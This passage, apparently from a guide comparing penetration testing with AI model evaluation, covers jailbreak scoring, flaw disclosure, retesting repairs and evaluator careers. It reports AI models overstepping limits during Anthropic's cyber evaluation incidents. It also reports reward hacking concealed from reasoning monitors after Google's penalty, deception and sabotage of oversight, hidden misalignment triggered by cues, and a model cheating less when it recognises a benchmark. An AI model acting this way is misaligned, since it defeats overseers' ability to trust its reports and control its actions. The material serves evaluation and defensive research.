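CNAS proposed a rival scheme in which government agencies would do the grading. One of its criteria is whether a jailbreak keeps working through a long conversation or a long agentic task, which matters for hacking. Resilient Cyber, whose author helped found another scoring project, objects that Anthropic's scale leaves out where the model is running. The same jailbreak is far more dangerous in an agent that controls a company's servers than in a customer-service chatbot. CVSS base scores have long drawn the same complaint, and the remedy would again depend on customers doing extra work that most of them skip.

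### Scoring the request and the response

*How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) describes how Scale AI rates individual conversations. The article is partly an advertisement, since Scale sells this kind of testing to AI developers, companies and governments, but the method is worth borrowing.

Graders score the request before reading the reply, because the more dangerous a reply is, the more malicious the request looks. They then score how much closer the reply brought the user to causing harm, judged by what the user would still have to supply. Working code scores higher than an explanation because the user no longer has to write the code, only choose a target. The two scores together determine whether a finding is rated P0 (critical), P1 (high) or P2 (medium). For example, a reply containing a working scanner is P2 if the user wanted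 to check their own code and P0 if the user named a target.

Graders judge the whole conversation, so if three harmless-looking fragments add up to a working tool, they grade the exchange as if the model had provided the tool. They also mark a refusal of a legitimate request as a failure, which pentesters have no reason to do when rating severity.

Scale's grading scheme gives users no credit for claiming to be penetration testers, which is reasonable because anyone can make that claim. But a real tester's authorization is in a signed letter that the graders never see, so the scheme can't distinguish a tester from an attacker when both name a target. It also measures help differently from Anthropic's scale. If a model supplied a working Log4j attack today, Scale's graders would presumably still count it as substantial help, though Anthropic's would give it a zero.

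In September 2026, Scale tested six models on 1,849 single prompts, using an AI judge to grade the answers. The worst model, which is openly available, gave harmful and usable answers to 44% of the prompts, while every closed frontier model did so for less than 16%. However, Scale recommends testing models as coding agents, because attackers use them that way, and these figures cover only single prompts.

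### Telling the developer and telling the world

When outside researchers find a flaw in ordinary software, the accepted practice is coordinated disclosure. *Coordinated Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) describes this as telling the vendor first and the public only after the vendor has had enough time to fix the flaw. The wait is usually a few months. If many products share the flaw, a coordinator such as the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University contacts all their makers. The flaw then gets a number in a public catalogue, Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), so that everyone can check whether their software has it.

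Delaying publication of a software flaw works because a patch is normally ready by the end of the delay. CSET compared disclosure policies and found that patches for machine-learning systems often fix a flaw only partly and can make the system slower or less useful. A published jailbreak may therefore still work on a patched model after a few changes of wording. It may also work on other companies' models, and nobody can recall the copies of an open model. However, a developer that hosts its own model can add a filter for every customer at once, whereas software vendors have to wait for customers to install an update.

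A dangerous ability is even harder to report, because waiting doesn't remove it. Hospitals need to know that attacks have become cheaper, but criminals can learn from the same announcement which model to try. Evaluators can publish the success rate, the cost and the conditions without the working attack, though this makes the claim harder for other researchers to check.

#### Flaw reports at DEF CON

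In August 2024, the organisers of a red-teaming event at DEF CON tried to make reports on language models as rigorous as security reports. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger et al., 2024) describes the event, in which 495 people examined OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, and filed 200 reports. A panel of staff responsible for the model's safety judged the reports and paid out $7,400 of a $10,000 prize fund.

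The organisers had to define a flaw before anyone could report one. They defined it as behaviour that contradicted the model card, a document stating what the model was for and how it should behave. They deliberately filled the card with claims the model couldn't meet. The panel then judged whether each report was important, whether the evidence supported it, and whether the behaviour contradicted the card.

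Most hackers submitted a single prompt that had produced one bad answer, as they would for an ordinary software bug. The panel sent most of these back because everyone already knew such failures occurred, and it wanted evidence of systematic ones. To keep participants motivated, the panel introduced $50 awards for interesting single prompts and kept the $500 awards for systematic failures. Participants then submitted many jailbreaks, and by the end of the first day the panel had stopped paying $50 for them. One security engineer was frustrated when the panel rejected his single prompts, and again when it ruled out jailbreaks, but the $50 awards in between kept him going. He learned to build a body of evidence and earned $2,350.

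The event's software logged every prompt and answer, so nobody could submit the model's failures and hide its successes. Another participant showed that OLMo readily gave legal advice, some of it invented. In response, the panel added a warning to the model card, which helps users who read it, but the model went on giving legal advice. The panel also discovered that the filter was set more permissively than intended, so some of the flaws attributed to the model came from how the filter had been connected to it.

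#### A shared system, partly built

*General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, 2025) summarises a proposal by 34 researchers for a similar process across the industry. Researchers would report flaws on one standard form covering the system, how to reproduce the flaw, the policy it violates and how often it appears. A central office would pass each report to every affected company and decide when to tell the public. Developers would add the legal safe harbour discussed earlier and bounties for safety flaws as well as security flaws.

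In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 12 reporting systems. One collected seven pieces of information and another 53, and only three accepted anonymous reports. The form they built as a replacement, also called FLARE-AI, requires six answers and can prepare one report for many recipients. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) acknowledge in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* that when the form came out in July 2026, it was a demonstration that delivered reports to only a few organisations. It can send reports to the CERT Coordination Center, whose staff can contact other vendors and issue CVE numbers, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*.

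*Mind the Gap* (2024) argues that adapting existing processes to AI is "doomed to fail", partly because nobody has settled who owns a vulnerability in an AI system. FLARE-AI avoids some of that difficulty by accepting reports of any kind of flaw and sending them to several places, but receiving a report doesn't oblige anyone to act on it.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) report in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from their vulnerability programmes. Google argues that such problems need long-term work. Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagree, because some defences can block a whole class of jailbreaks after a few examples. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI's safety address about a jailbreak that had produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and got only an automatic reply. Both authors have a stake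 in the matter, since Gleave's organisation tests models for developers, but failing to answer such a report is hard to excuse.

The best exception is Anthropic's programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. Anyone can submit a jailbreak without signing a confidentiality agreement, tell other affected developers about it, and publish it after agreeing the timing with Anthropic. The programme pays nothing and covers only hacking. Anthropic's programme for biological and chemical weapons is still closed, so Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that Anthropic opened the cyber programme more because of pressure from the government shutdown than because of the severity of the risk.

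### Anthropic's two accounts of the cause

A pentest report should name the root cause of a flaw. If the flaw is in a search box, the tester can usually point to the cause in the code. Anthropic tried to name the cause of its summer incidents and had to revise its explanation within two months.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) appeared on 30 July, a week after staff began searching the records. It called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". It said the models believed the real companies were part of the exercise because the prompts had told them they had no internet access. In September Anthropic concluded that the models' reasoning had been biased and reckless. It regretted making strong claims about what Claude believed "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

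Some of the contrary evidence was already in the July report. Mythos 5 had written early on that publishing its package on the real internet would be "NOT okay", then decided that the setting was staged, partly because the machines gave the year as 2026. Opus 4.7 had recognised its target as real and carried on. The July report also treated it as somewhat reassuring that the newest model had stopped by itself, until replays suggested that this was largely luck.

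By September, Anthropic had better methods than reading the models' explanations. Staff replayed the runs with altered evidence and examined the models' internal activity, though the latter gave only weak evidence. They also found that Mythos 5 was more likely to acknowledge possible harm when told that no outside observer would see its answer. An evaluator who asked only once could have reported either answer as the model's belief.

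The July account was still right about prevention, since isolating the test environment would have stopped these incidents. Its mistake was to treat the open connection as an explanation of the models' conduct too. Evaluators can avoid this by reporting separately what a model did, what it wrote about its reasons, and what they infer, and by labeling the inference provisional until someone tests it. Anthropic had good reason to publish quickly, because other developers needed to check their own records, but it could have released the same facts on the same day and left the cause undetermined.

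### Who can change or delay the report

A pentest client normally controls who reads the report, which is reasonable when the flaws are in its own systems. Some AI developers have the same control, and they could use it to hide a danger to other people. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, Anthropic's closed bounty programme forbids participants from disclosing even repaired jailbreaks without its consent, and OpenAI's confidentiality terms cover every prompt and finding. These terms let the developers block disclosure indefinitely, and may stop a researcher from warning another developer whose model has the same weakness.

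Contracted evaluators negotiate their own terms. For its investigation of the Claude incidents, METR got eight weeks, with an option to extend, and access to records from outside the period of the incidents. Anthropic's employees are allowed to share confidential information with it. These terms determine what METR can learn. Freedom to publish is a separate matter, and a report should state near the beginning whether the developer can cut or withhold any of it. Even an evaluator with full freedom to publish may soften a criticism if it needs access to the developer's next model.

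A developer can reasonably ask to remove working attack instructions, private data and trade secrets from a report, and to delay publication briefly while it repairs a safeguard, but not to change a success rate or a conclusion. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say confidentiality agreements should protect harmful outputs and full prompts but let researchers describe their work in general terms after a repair or a fixed period. They also want exceptions that let researchers tell governments and other affected developers.

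The scope for Heron 3 did not settle any of this. Quay Street delivers its report on 12 February, and Larkfield decides on the release ten days later. They could agree that Larkfield has five working days to mark passages that would help an attacker, and that Quay Street will remove those passages and show where they were. Quay Street could then publish its conclusions on 1 April, whether or not the repairs are finished. Without a fixed date, Larkfield could postpone publication indefinitely by continuing to work on the repairs.

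## Fixing what was found and testing again

A pentester closes a finding by repeating the attack and confirming that it fails. In the sales application, a programmer changes the few lines that pass typed text to the database. The tester then logs in as an ordinary salesperson, pastes the same command into the search box and gets no records. A careful tester also tries some variations, checks the order form that the same programmers wrote, and makes sure an ordinary search still works. This might all take an hour.

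An hour is enough because the flaw has a location, the repair changes little else, and the company can take the old version out of use. The software around a model often meets these conditions too, although the model itself is harder to repair. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues at Microsoft, 2025) describes an ordinary software flaw in a generative AI video application, which relied on an outdated version of FFmpeg, a common video tool. An attacker could upload a crafted file and use it to reach internal systems. The repair was also ordinary. The application's developers updated FFmpeg and moved it to an isolated environment with no network access.

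### Training against a jailbreak

When testers find a jailbreak, the developer can collect examples of it, write the refusals the model should have given, and train the model on them. Training slightly adjusts a huge number of values inside the model, so nobody can tell which attacks the fix covers by reading those adjustments. The model may learn to resist a whole family of attacks or only the wording in the examples.

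Microsoft has found that safety training doesn't always carry over well from one kind of input to another. After their initial training, it trained its Phi-3.5 models only in English, yet their refusals and resistance to jailbreaks held up surprisingly well in Chinese, Spanish and Dutch. But a different model, which could read images, usually refused illegal requests typed as text and often complied when testers put the instructions on top of a picture. A retest using only typed requests would have made that model look safe.

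Bullwinkel and colleagues therefore recommend break-fix cycles, which alternate attacks and repairs until the model resists a wide range of attacks. Microsoft used them for its Phi-3 models. A repair can introduce new risks, so they think attackers and defenders may do better by working together continuously. The invented Heron 3 scope allows only one retest. That would be enough for a flaw in a search box but is probably too little for a jailbreak, because testers may find a new wording that works and the contract doesn't include another round to test a second fix.

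A repair can also block legitimate requests. Larkfield could stop a ransomware jailbreak by training Heron 3 to refuse anything that mentions ransomware, but then hospital staff couldn't get its help recovering their files after a ransomware attack.

### How narrow training spreads

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues found that training a model on one narrow task could change its behaviour on unrelated subjects. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests with answers that contained insecure code. The users hadn't asked for insecure code, and the answers didn't warn them about it. When the researchers then asked the model about other subjects, some of its answers told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick money, or advocated wiping out humanity. They named this effect emergent misalignment.

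The insecure code alone doesn't seem to explain the emergent misalignment. In the original experiment, models trained on a comparison set where users asked for insecure code for educational purposes showed no emergent misalignment. One explanation is that the model learns from the intention the examples imply, as well as from the code.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI reproduced and extended the effect in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They trained GPT-4o on bad advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. Every set of bad advice had a stronger effect than the insecure code, while good advice in the same fields had none. When asked for quick ways to make money, the model trained on bad car advice gave suggestions that included robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. Rewarding a reasoning model for wrong answers also produced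 the effect. Rewarding shortcuts on real coding tasks didn't cause broad misalignment, but it increased deception and sabotage of oversight.

Wang and colleagues also compared the model's internal activity before and after training. They found a pattern they called a "toxic persona", which was active in every misaligned model they examined. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and weakening it suppressed the misbehaviour in the fine-tuned models. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found similar patterns in four openly available models. Strengthening a single pattern made an aligned model give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. Researchers still disagree about the cause of the misalignment, but these results suggest that fine-tuning strengthens a character the model already learned from its original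 training text, which would help explain why a few thousand examples can change so much.

The broadest replication comes from ETH Zürich. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) trained eight open models on 13 datasets and tested them on 3,202 items covering eight kinds of bad behaviour, excluding items on the same subject as the training data. For 12 of the datasets, they trained control models on the same prompts with good answers, which had almost no effect. They trained each model only once on each dataset, so chance may account for some of the smaller differences.

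Domingues and colleagues criticise earlier studies for using only a handful to about fifty questions, and for reporting a single rate that depends on the choice of grader. In their own tests, models with nearly the same overall rate often misbehaved in very different ways. A model's overall score could therefore stay the same after a repair even though its behaviour had changed.

The insecure-code results show that the subject of the training data is a poor guide to what training will change. An evaluator should therefore rerun tests even on subjects unrelated to the repair, whereas a pentester can retest a repaired search box without retesting the payroll system. The results don't show that safety repairs make models malicious, because a developer repairing a jailbreak trains on refusals, not on insecure code.

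### Repairs that hide the problem

Emergent misalignment seemed easy to repair at first. Wang and colleagues took a model that had been trained on insecure code and fine-tuned it on just 200 harmless examples, after which their tests no longer found any misalignment.

In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) tested whether repairs like this remove the behaviour or only hide it. They trained models on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless conversation. Even after all 10,000, a model could pass the standard questions but still give misaligned answers when the prompt resembled the insecure code data, for instance by asking for the answer as a Python string.

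They found the same pattern when they mixed the insecure code with harmless conversations from the start:

| Model | Share of insecure code in training | Misaligned answers, standard questions | Misaligned answers, same questions in Python format |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 20% | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 90% | Below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20% | Below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90% | Below 2.1% | 43.3% |

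In another experiment, 20% of the training recipes contained poison, and the poisoned ones were all for fish. After training on them, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip. An outside tester who didn't know about the recipes would have no reason to mention fish, so evaluators who retest a model should ask what the developer trained it on.

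Dubiński and colleagues also tested inoculation prompting, which adds a statement to the training prompts that the bad behaviour is acceptable in that setting, in the hope that the model won't adopt it elsewhere. The models passed the standard tests, but similar statements could later trigger the misbehaviour, even when they meant the opposite. Hidden misalignment was lower when the training examples came from the model itself or included reasoning, which is closer to how Anthropic has used the method on real models.

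These experiments are small and artificial. The repairs reduced misbehaviour even when the prompts contained a cue, so they are still worth making. But if the evaluator retests with the same questions that revealed the problem, a clean result is weak evidence that the repair is complete.

### Google's accidental penalty

In October 2026 Google described a repair that made reward hacking harder to see. Reward hacking is when a model gets a high score through a shortcut instead of doing the task properly. During a small training run that was not part of any production model, Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning.

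Cheng (2026) quotes results from Google's safety report in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. Over the run, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning. But signs of hacking in its solutions increased by 26%, and the share of hacks it carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Mentions stayed roughly constant in a comparable run after Google removed the reasoning from view, which is evidence that the penalty caused the decline.

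A model can avoid such a penalty by taking fewer shortcuts or by writing about them less, and training rewards either change. If a reviewer had found the shortcuts by reading the model's reasoning, then searched for the same words after the repair, the 61% drop would have looked like a large improvement, and the reviewer might have closed the finding. The reviewer would have had to inspect the solutions to see that the shortcuts continued.

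Pentesters see a version of this mistake when a programmer stops the search page from displaying the staff records but still lets the database run whatever command somebody types. The original attack then appears to fail. A good tester types a command that makes the database wait ten seconds and times the response, because a delay means the flaw is still there.

At the end of Google's run, the model still mentioned nearly two-thirds of its hacks in its reasoning, so reading the reasoning remained useful. Google gives this result as a reason for its decision not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning (Dragan and Popa, 2026, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*). Evaluators can also look for evidence in the model's internal activity. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) describes an internal signal that accompanies reward hacking and detectors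 that find it as the model works. Goodfire sells tools for studying models' internals, so it has an interest in this approach. If a developer used such a detector as a penalty in training, the model might learn to avoid the detector too, so at least one check should stay out of training.

A model that recognises a retest can also pass it without having improved. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the blogger peralice (2026) reports that Anthropic's model hardly ever cheated in most of their test environments. In one where it did, its cheating rate fell from 34% to 7% when the prompt said the environment was part of a benchmark. The previous version's rate fell only from 57% to 53%. Peralice calls this result, which came from a couple of days' work on a single environment, very tentative, but it is still a good reason to hide a retest among ordinary tasks.

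### Copies nobody can withdraw

A developer can't repair the copies of an open model that people have already downloaded, and anyone who downloads a newer version can undo its safeguards. Domingues and colleagues review research showing that a small amount of fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals, sometimes even when the training examples are harmless.

Old copies of ordinary software remain in use too, but the people running them are usually the ones at risk, so they have a reason to update. Someone running an old copy of a model may be an attacker, who will prefer the version without the repair. If a model's weights will be made public, evaluators should therefore test and retest it before release and treat what it can do without safeguards as the most important result.

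### A retest for Heron 3

Software developers keep a test for each flaw they have repaired and run it on every new version, in case a later change brings the flaw back. These regression tests transfer easily to models, and OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra against old jailbreaks in this way. Developers still need to run each attack many times, and once they have trained a model on an attack, passing that test may mean only that the model has learned the example.

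Suppose Quay Street's testers found 30 prompts that got Heron 3 to help with a ransom attack, most of them by presenting the attack as a scene in a novel. Quay Street could give Larkfield 20 to use in the repair and keep the other 10 for the retest.

| Retest | Problem it could reveal |
|---|---|
| Run each of the 20 disclosed prompts 300 times | The repair failed, or works only some of the time |
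| Run the ten undisclosed prompts 300 times each | The model learned only the examples |
| Have new testers spend 40 hours inventing attacks | The weakness has moved |
| Ask about unrelated subjects, with and without a request to answer as a scene in a novel | The training changed other behaviour, perhaps only when a cue is present |
| Ask the questions a hospital's security staff would ask | The model now refuses legitimate work |

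If a prompt fails in all 300 runs, its true success rate is probably below about 1%. The 40 hours of new attacks are probably the most informative part, because Larkfield has not seen them and the model has not been trained on them.

Holding back a third of the findings for a few weeks does little harm here, because Heron 3 isn't on sale yet. A pentest client would rightly object, because its systems are exposed until it repairs them. Quay Street should disclose the last ten prompts as soon as the retest is over. Once Larkfield trains on them, the next retest will need new ones.

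### Defences outside the model

Developers can also repair the software around a model, which behaves much more like the systems pentesters are used to. Bullwinkel and colleagues advise assuming that a model could produce any output if it reads text from an untrusted source, and that it could reveal any private information it has been given. For example, an email assistant reads messages from strangers, so its developer can make the surrounding software block messages to new addresses until the user approves them. A hidden instruction might still fool the model, but the model couldn't send the user's files to a thief without that approval. The fix is in a specific part of the software, so a pentester can retest it in the usual way.

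Protection against misuse also has several layers. The contents list of Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) includes training, safeguards that operate while people use the model, monitoring after launch, action against accounts, and trusted access. Suppose a model's refusals and a separate filter each miss 10% of harmful requests. If their mistakes were unrelated, 1% would get past both, but if the same disguises work against both, the figure could be close to 10%. Evaluators therefore need to test the layers together as well as separately.

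Filters are also quicker to repair than the model. When monitoring reveals a new jailbreak, the developer can block it and close the accounts that used it without altering the model's other behaviour, then take more time over retraining. Security teams already respond to new attacks this way, and their experience of watching logs, judging urgency and deciding whom to alert transfers well. The developer still needs to retest the new filter on harmless requests, because a rule written in a hurry often blocks too much.

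### Are the flaws unpatchable?

*From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) claims that AI systems often contain bugs that can't be patched. One example is the adversarial image, which is altered slightly so that a model misidentifies what it shows. Researchers have studied such images for over a decade with little progress on a general defence, whereas a small code change fixes many ordinary software flaws.

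They point out that computer security also has flaws that can't be patched. Spectre is a class of flaws in modern processors, which save time by guessing what work will come next and starting it early. An attacker can use traces of that work to learn secrets. The Border Gateway Protocol, which directs traffic between the networks that make up the internet, has an insecure design but is too widely used to replace. Engineers block the attacks they know about, make others harder, and add further layers of defence.

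The comparison with Spectre is apt because both weaknesses come from something useful. Microsoft found that its larger Phi-3 models were generally better at following instructions, and suspects that this can also make a model easier to jailbreak.

A theoretical argument also supports the claim. If a model has any chance of producing an output, some sufficiently long prompt will draw it out. But the argument doesn't establish how much time an attacker would need to find that prompt, and it applies only to the model, so a filter might still block the prompt or the answer.

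Attackers now have to work harder to jailbreak models. Bullwinkel and colleagues wrote in January 2025 that most models took little effort to jailbreak. By 2026 OpenAI's newest models refused far more of the requests in its jailbreak tests, and the attacks that still worked on Anthropic's models mostly adapted to each refusal. It is fair to call jailbreaks as a class "unpatchable", but repairs are still worthwhile. The extra effort they demand may be enough to stop the three criminals in the Heron 3 scope, even if it only delays a government.

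Sinha and colleagues recommend recording the general weakness and each specific attack separately, as security catalogues already do for software. Quay Street could then close its finding on the novel-scene prompts if those prompts no longer work in the retest, and keep a second entry open for jailbreaks in general. That entry should record how many hours the testers needed to find a working attack before and after the repair. If they needed three hours before the repair and found nothing in 40 hours after it, Larkfield would have good evidence that the repair helped, and a figure to compare with the next version.

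## Careers, training and independence

Quay Street would need people with different kinds of training to retest Heron 3. Inventing attacks for 40 hours is ordinary work for a pentester, but deciding how many runs each prompt needs, and what can be concluded from 300 refusals, is closer to laboratory science. Pentesters can show clients that they are qualified through examinations, professional titles and accredited firms. Model evaluators have nothing comparable yet, and employers mostly look for researchers and software engineers.

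### How pentesters qualify

Many beginners learn by attacking deliberately flawed practice machines that companies such as Hack The Box put online. The tester who blogs as rootinator (2026) describes a six-month plan, with two months of guided lessons, three months of practice machines and some bug bounty work, and a last month of studying eight or nine hours a day. CTF contests and bug bounties also give beginners something to show an employer before they have had clients.

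The plan prepares candidates for OSCP+, a practical exam from the training company OffSec. They have 23 hours and 45 minutes to break into six machines while an invigilator watches remotely. Three are standalone machines worth 20 points each. The other three form a small company's Windows network worth 40 points, and OffSec supplies a username and password for it, as if an intruder had already stolen them. The pass mark is 70. Candidates then have another 24 hours to write a report detailed enough for a competent reader to repeat every attack. A candidate who breaks into a machine but documents the attack badly may get no points for it.

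A new tester usually joins a consultancy, which tests many clients' systems, or a large company's in-house team, which gets to know one network well. In Britain the later steps are fairly formal. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) runs CHECK, a scheme for penetration testing firms. CHECK is mandatory for government and public-sector systems that hold classified data, according to *A buyer's guide to CHECK in 2025* (Cradduck, 2025). NCSC's *Assured CHECK Scheme Standard* (2024) requires team members to hold the UK Cyber Security Council's Practitioner title, team leaders to hold its higher Principal title, and both to have security clearance. Testers previously qualified by passing particular exams, including those of CREST, an industry body that accredits testing firms and certifies individuals.

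Senior testers spend more of their time on clients and colleagues than junior testers do. IT Jobs Watch's *CHECK Team Leader Jobs* covers a sample of 18 British adverts from 2025. Nine mentioned mentoring, ten mentioned CREST certification and five mentioned OSCP. *Duel CHECK Team Leader*, an advert from the consultancy Pentest People, describes a leader who manages complex tests from the first scoping discussion onwards.

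Clients value certification because they can rarely judge a test themselves. A thorough tester and a careless one might both deliver a report with two minor findings, and the client would not know which had missed something. CHECK also gives the client a named leader who is responsible for the team's behaviour and advice and can be reached throughout the test.

It is less clear how well certificates measure skill. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025) argues that they are reliable signs of competence because certified people are preferred in hiring and paid more. This is good evidence that employers trust certificates, but weak evidence that certified people find more flaws. One professional in the study listed no certificate but had found a serious flaw in software with at least 10,000 users.

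The exams also leave out much of the job. Every OSCP+ machine has a way in, and candidates never have to agree a scope or persuade a manager to pay for a repair. *Understanding Hackers' Work* (2023), an interview study of security testers, raises the possibility that real penetration testing differs from the codified methods. The basic OSCP lasts for life, but since November 2024 new holders also get a "plus" that OffSec withdraws after three years unless they renew it, for example by passing another exam. The tester behind frostguardsec sees no reason for anyone with three years' experience to spend $799 on renewal when they could learn something new. That is probably right for the tester, but a client has some use for evidence that a tester's skills are current.

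### Who evaluates models

An OSCP may be less relevant to a job on the AI Security Institute's misuse team than it seems. In its *Misuse Red Team* advert, which closed on 30 September 2026, the institute mainly wanted research experience with large language models, publications at leading machine-learning conferences, and the ability to write clean code for experiments. Experience of red-teaming other systems was only an advantage. The team does attack safeguards, but much of its work is building software that attacks them automatically.

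METR also puts engineering first. Its 2026 advert, *Member of Technical Staff, Evaluation Execution*, requires software engineering skills, speed and close attention to detail, including the ability to spot bugs in the records of a model's runs. In 2024 METR asked evaluators for written research that dealt carefully with validity and confounders (outside factors that could explain a result), and listed cybersecurity as a bonus. A third post, in METR (2026), is for an engineer to run the cloud systems that host thousands of test environments at once.

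| Post | Pay a year | Main requirements | Advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Security Institute, misuse red team | £65,000–£145,000 | Language-model research, publications, experiment code | Red-teaming, AI security, work on alignment |
| METR, evaluation execution | $286,000–$503,000 | Software engineering, speed, attention to detail | Research judgement, project management, writing |
| METR, cloud infrastructure | $285,548–$428,581 | Eight years' experience with cloud systems, Python | Knowledge of language models and security practice |

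METR's *Careers* describes its base salaries as competitive with those at top AI labs, so they are a rough guide to what developers pay. British public employers pay much less. In June 2026 The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI and data science, offered an offensive security engineer £45,505 to £51,465. AISI's lowest level starts at £65,000, made up of a £39,850 civil service base salary and a £25,150 technical allowance. Much of the gap between the two therefore comes from AISI's freedom to pay the allowance.

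Frontier model evaluation has no recognised exam, so employers set their own tests. METR uses some combination of coding tests, take-home work and interviews, often with a paid trial of about two days in its office. Vetting is closer to what pentesters are used to. AISI requires a criminal record check and basic government clearance, and strongly prefers candidates who are eligible for a higher level.

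Pentesters who want to move into evaluation already know how to form hypotheses about an unfamiliar system, read logs and write a report that others can follow. Most would have to learn experiment design, enough statistics to estimate a rate and its uncertainty, and the engineering needed to run a model thousands of times. They are more valuable for building cyber ranges such as Zero Energy.

Evaluators also need biologists, psychologists and other experts to judge answers in their fields, and contract workers to talk to the models. In April 2025 METR was advertising for a remote "Model Interaction Contractor". Testing firms sometimes recruit ordinary users. One red teamer in China told researchers that their company looked for aggressive users and placed them among the professional testers to cause trouble.

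### Seventeen red teamers

That account comes from *Organization Matters* (Ren, Cheon and Li, 2025), which is based on interviews with 17 people in China who tested generative AI or worked closely with those who did. The researchers recruited through professional and social networks, then asked participants to suggest others. They used the first two interviews to improve their questions, and the other 15 lasted 46 minutes on average. They sorted what people said into 266 codes and looked for common themes.

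The group included staff at technology companies, employees of outside testing firms, university researchers, a product manager and a risk expert. Only two were women, and more than half had under a year's experience. Most of their work concerned harmful text and images, so the findings may not apply to teams that test for hacking or weapons. The sample is also too small to show how common a problem is.

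Many participants had duties beyond attacking models. One began the day by reading about new threats, then designed and ran attacks, and finished by recommending repairs to other departments. In security, a separate "blue team" of defenders often does the last task. Combining the roles saves money and speeds up repairs, but one participant thought testers who worked closely with developers became less creative, because they knew how the developers had trained the model and looked for faults where the developers expected them.

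Some testers worked from fixed keyword lists. An outside expert on a government project received a list of 4,000 to 5,000 sensitive terms, compiled by government agencies and monitoring firms, and wrote prompts to see whether the model would repeat them. At a social media company, four people divided up a list and discussed only the words on it. A list makes testing quick and gives every tester the same standard, but a model can give dangerous advice without using a listed word, and nobody on such a team is assigned to look for such advice. An engineer at an online shopping company said the company aimed to be the second-least compliant in its industry, because it expected regulators to pursue only the worst.

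Red teams also had little power. Eleven participants described testing that began only after the software was built, and four described testing just before release, when a serious finding would cause an expensive delay. Testers of one weather forecasting system found that they could issue fake disaster warnings and pause the sensors that fed the AI. Managers at first thought the fake warnings might make good publicity. Once they understood the flaw, which the blue team could not fix, they angrily ordered the attacks to stop. Another tester's boss hinted on the fifth day that the blue team should win. In one government project, six junior testers faced 17 senior engineers, and another red team consisted of four part-time interns.

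A pentest client can stop a test too. But under CHECK, the report must list any restrictions the client imposed and explain changes to the test's boundaries, so a reader would know that the testers had stopped early and why.

#### Disturbing material

Unlike a database flaw, the material that testers of generative AI examine can be upsetting. They may spend whole days reading threats or labelling violent and pornographic images. Ren and colleagues found that most of the companies offered no formal psychological support. Testers comforted one another or kept quiet, and one said that staff had to take responsibility for their own mental health. Those who worked with images and video seemed to find the work hardest.

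One of the two women said that male testers at her company who found the pornography work distressing left or moved to other tasks, and that managers gradually gave the work to women, whom they considered less likely to quit. This is largely one person's account of one workplace, but it suggests that managers had noticed the harm and responded by moving it to other staff.

The interviews are good evidence that the strain exists, but they can't establish how many testers suffer lasting harm. Automated filters could spare people some of the work, though people first have to label the material used to train the filters. In the meantime, employers can limit hours on the worst material and let staff refuse it without damaging their careers. METR's standing invitation to applicants mentions a "generous mental health allowance", but that helps only its own employees, and outside contractors do much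 of the worst labelling.

### Who pays the tester

A pentest client chooses the tester, pays the bill and decides whether to hire the same firm next year. The firm therefore has a reason to avoid embarrassing the client, and a cynical client can shop around for an easy test. But most clients want accurate results for their own protection, and a firm that misses an obvious flaw may face a legal claim or lose its reputation after a break-in.

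CHECK adds some outside supervision. If a client asks for a test that the firm knows won't reveal much about the system's weaknesses, the firm has to explain this and suggest an alternative. If the client insists, the firm must record its advice and the client's decision in the report. The firm's contract must also let it give NCSC a copy. Cradduck says NCSC reviews these reports and uses anonymised findings to identify national risks, so a firm that regularly overlooked problems to please clients would risk discovery.

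Model evaluators have fewer protections for their independence than penetration testers. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) argues that safety claims about AI rest entirely on tests that developers run themselves or buy from vendors they choose. "Entirely" is too strong, because AISI is publicly funded. But AISI still needs developers to provide their unreleased models, and a private evaluator may need their money too. Tech Policy Press describes many outside assessors as small organisations at risk of becoming financially dependent on the companies they assess.

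An honest evaluator doesn't solve the whole problem. After the summer's incidents, a commentary in Fortune (2026) objected that the organisations building the models also decide what counts as passing. It contrasted them with aircraft makers and drug companies, which can't approve their own products.

Hiring experts creates another conflict of interest. AISI advertises that new recruits will work with former staff of Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind. These former staff know how developers build and test frontier models, which few outsiders know. They may also have friends at those companies, hold shares in them or hope to return. Excluding everyone with such ties would leave far fewer qualified evaluators.

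### Accrediting AI auditors

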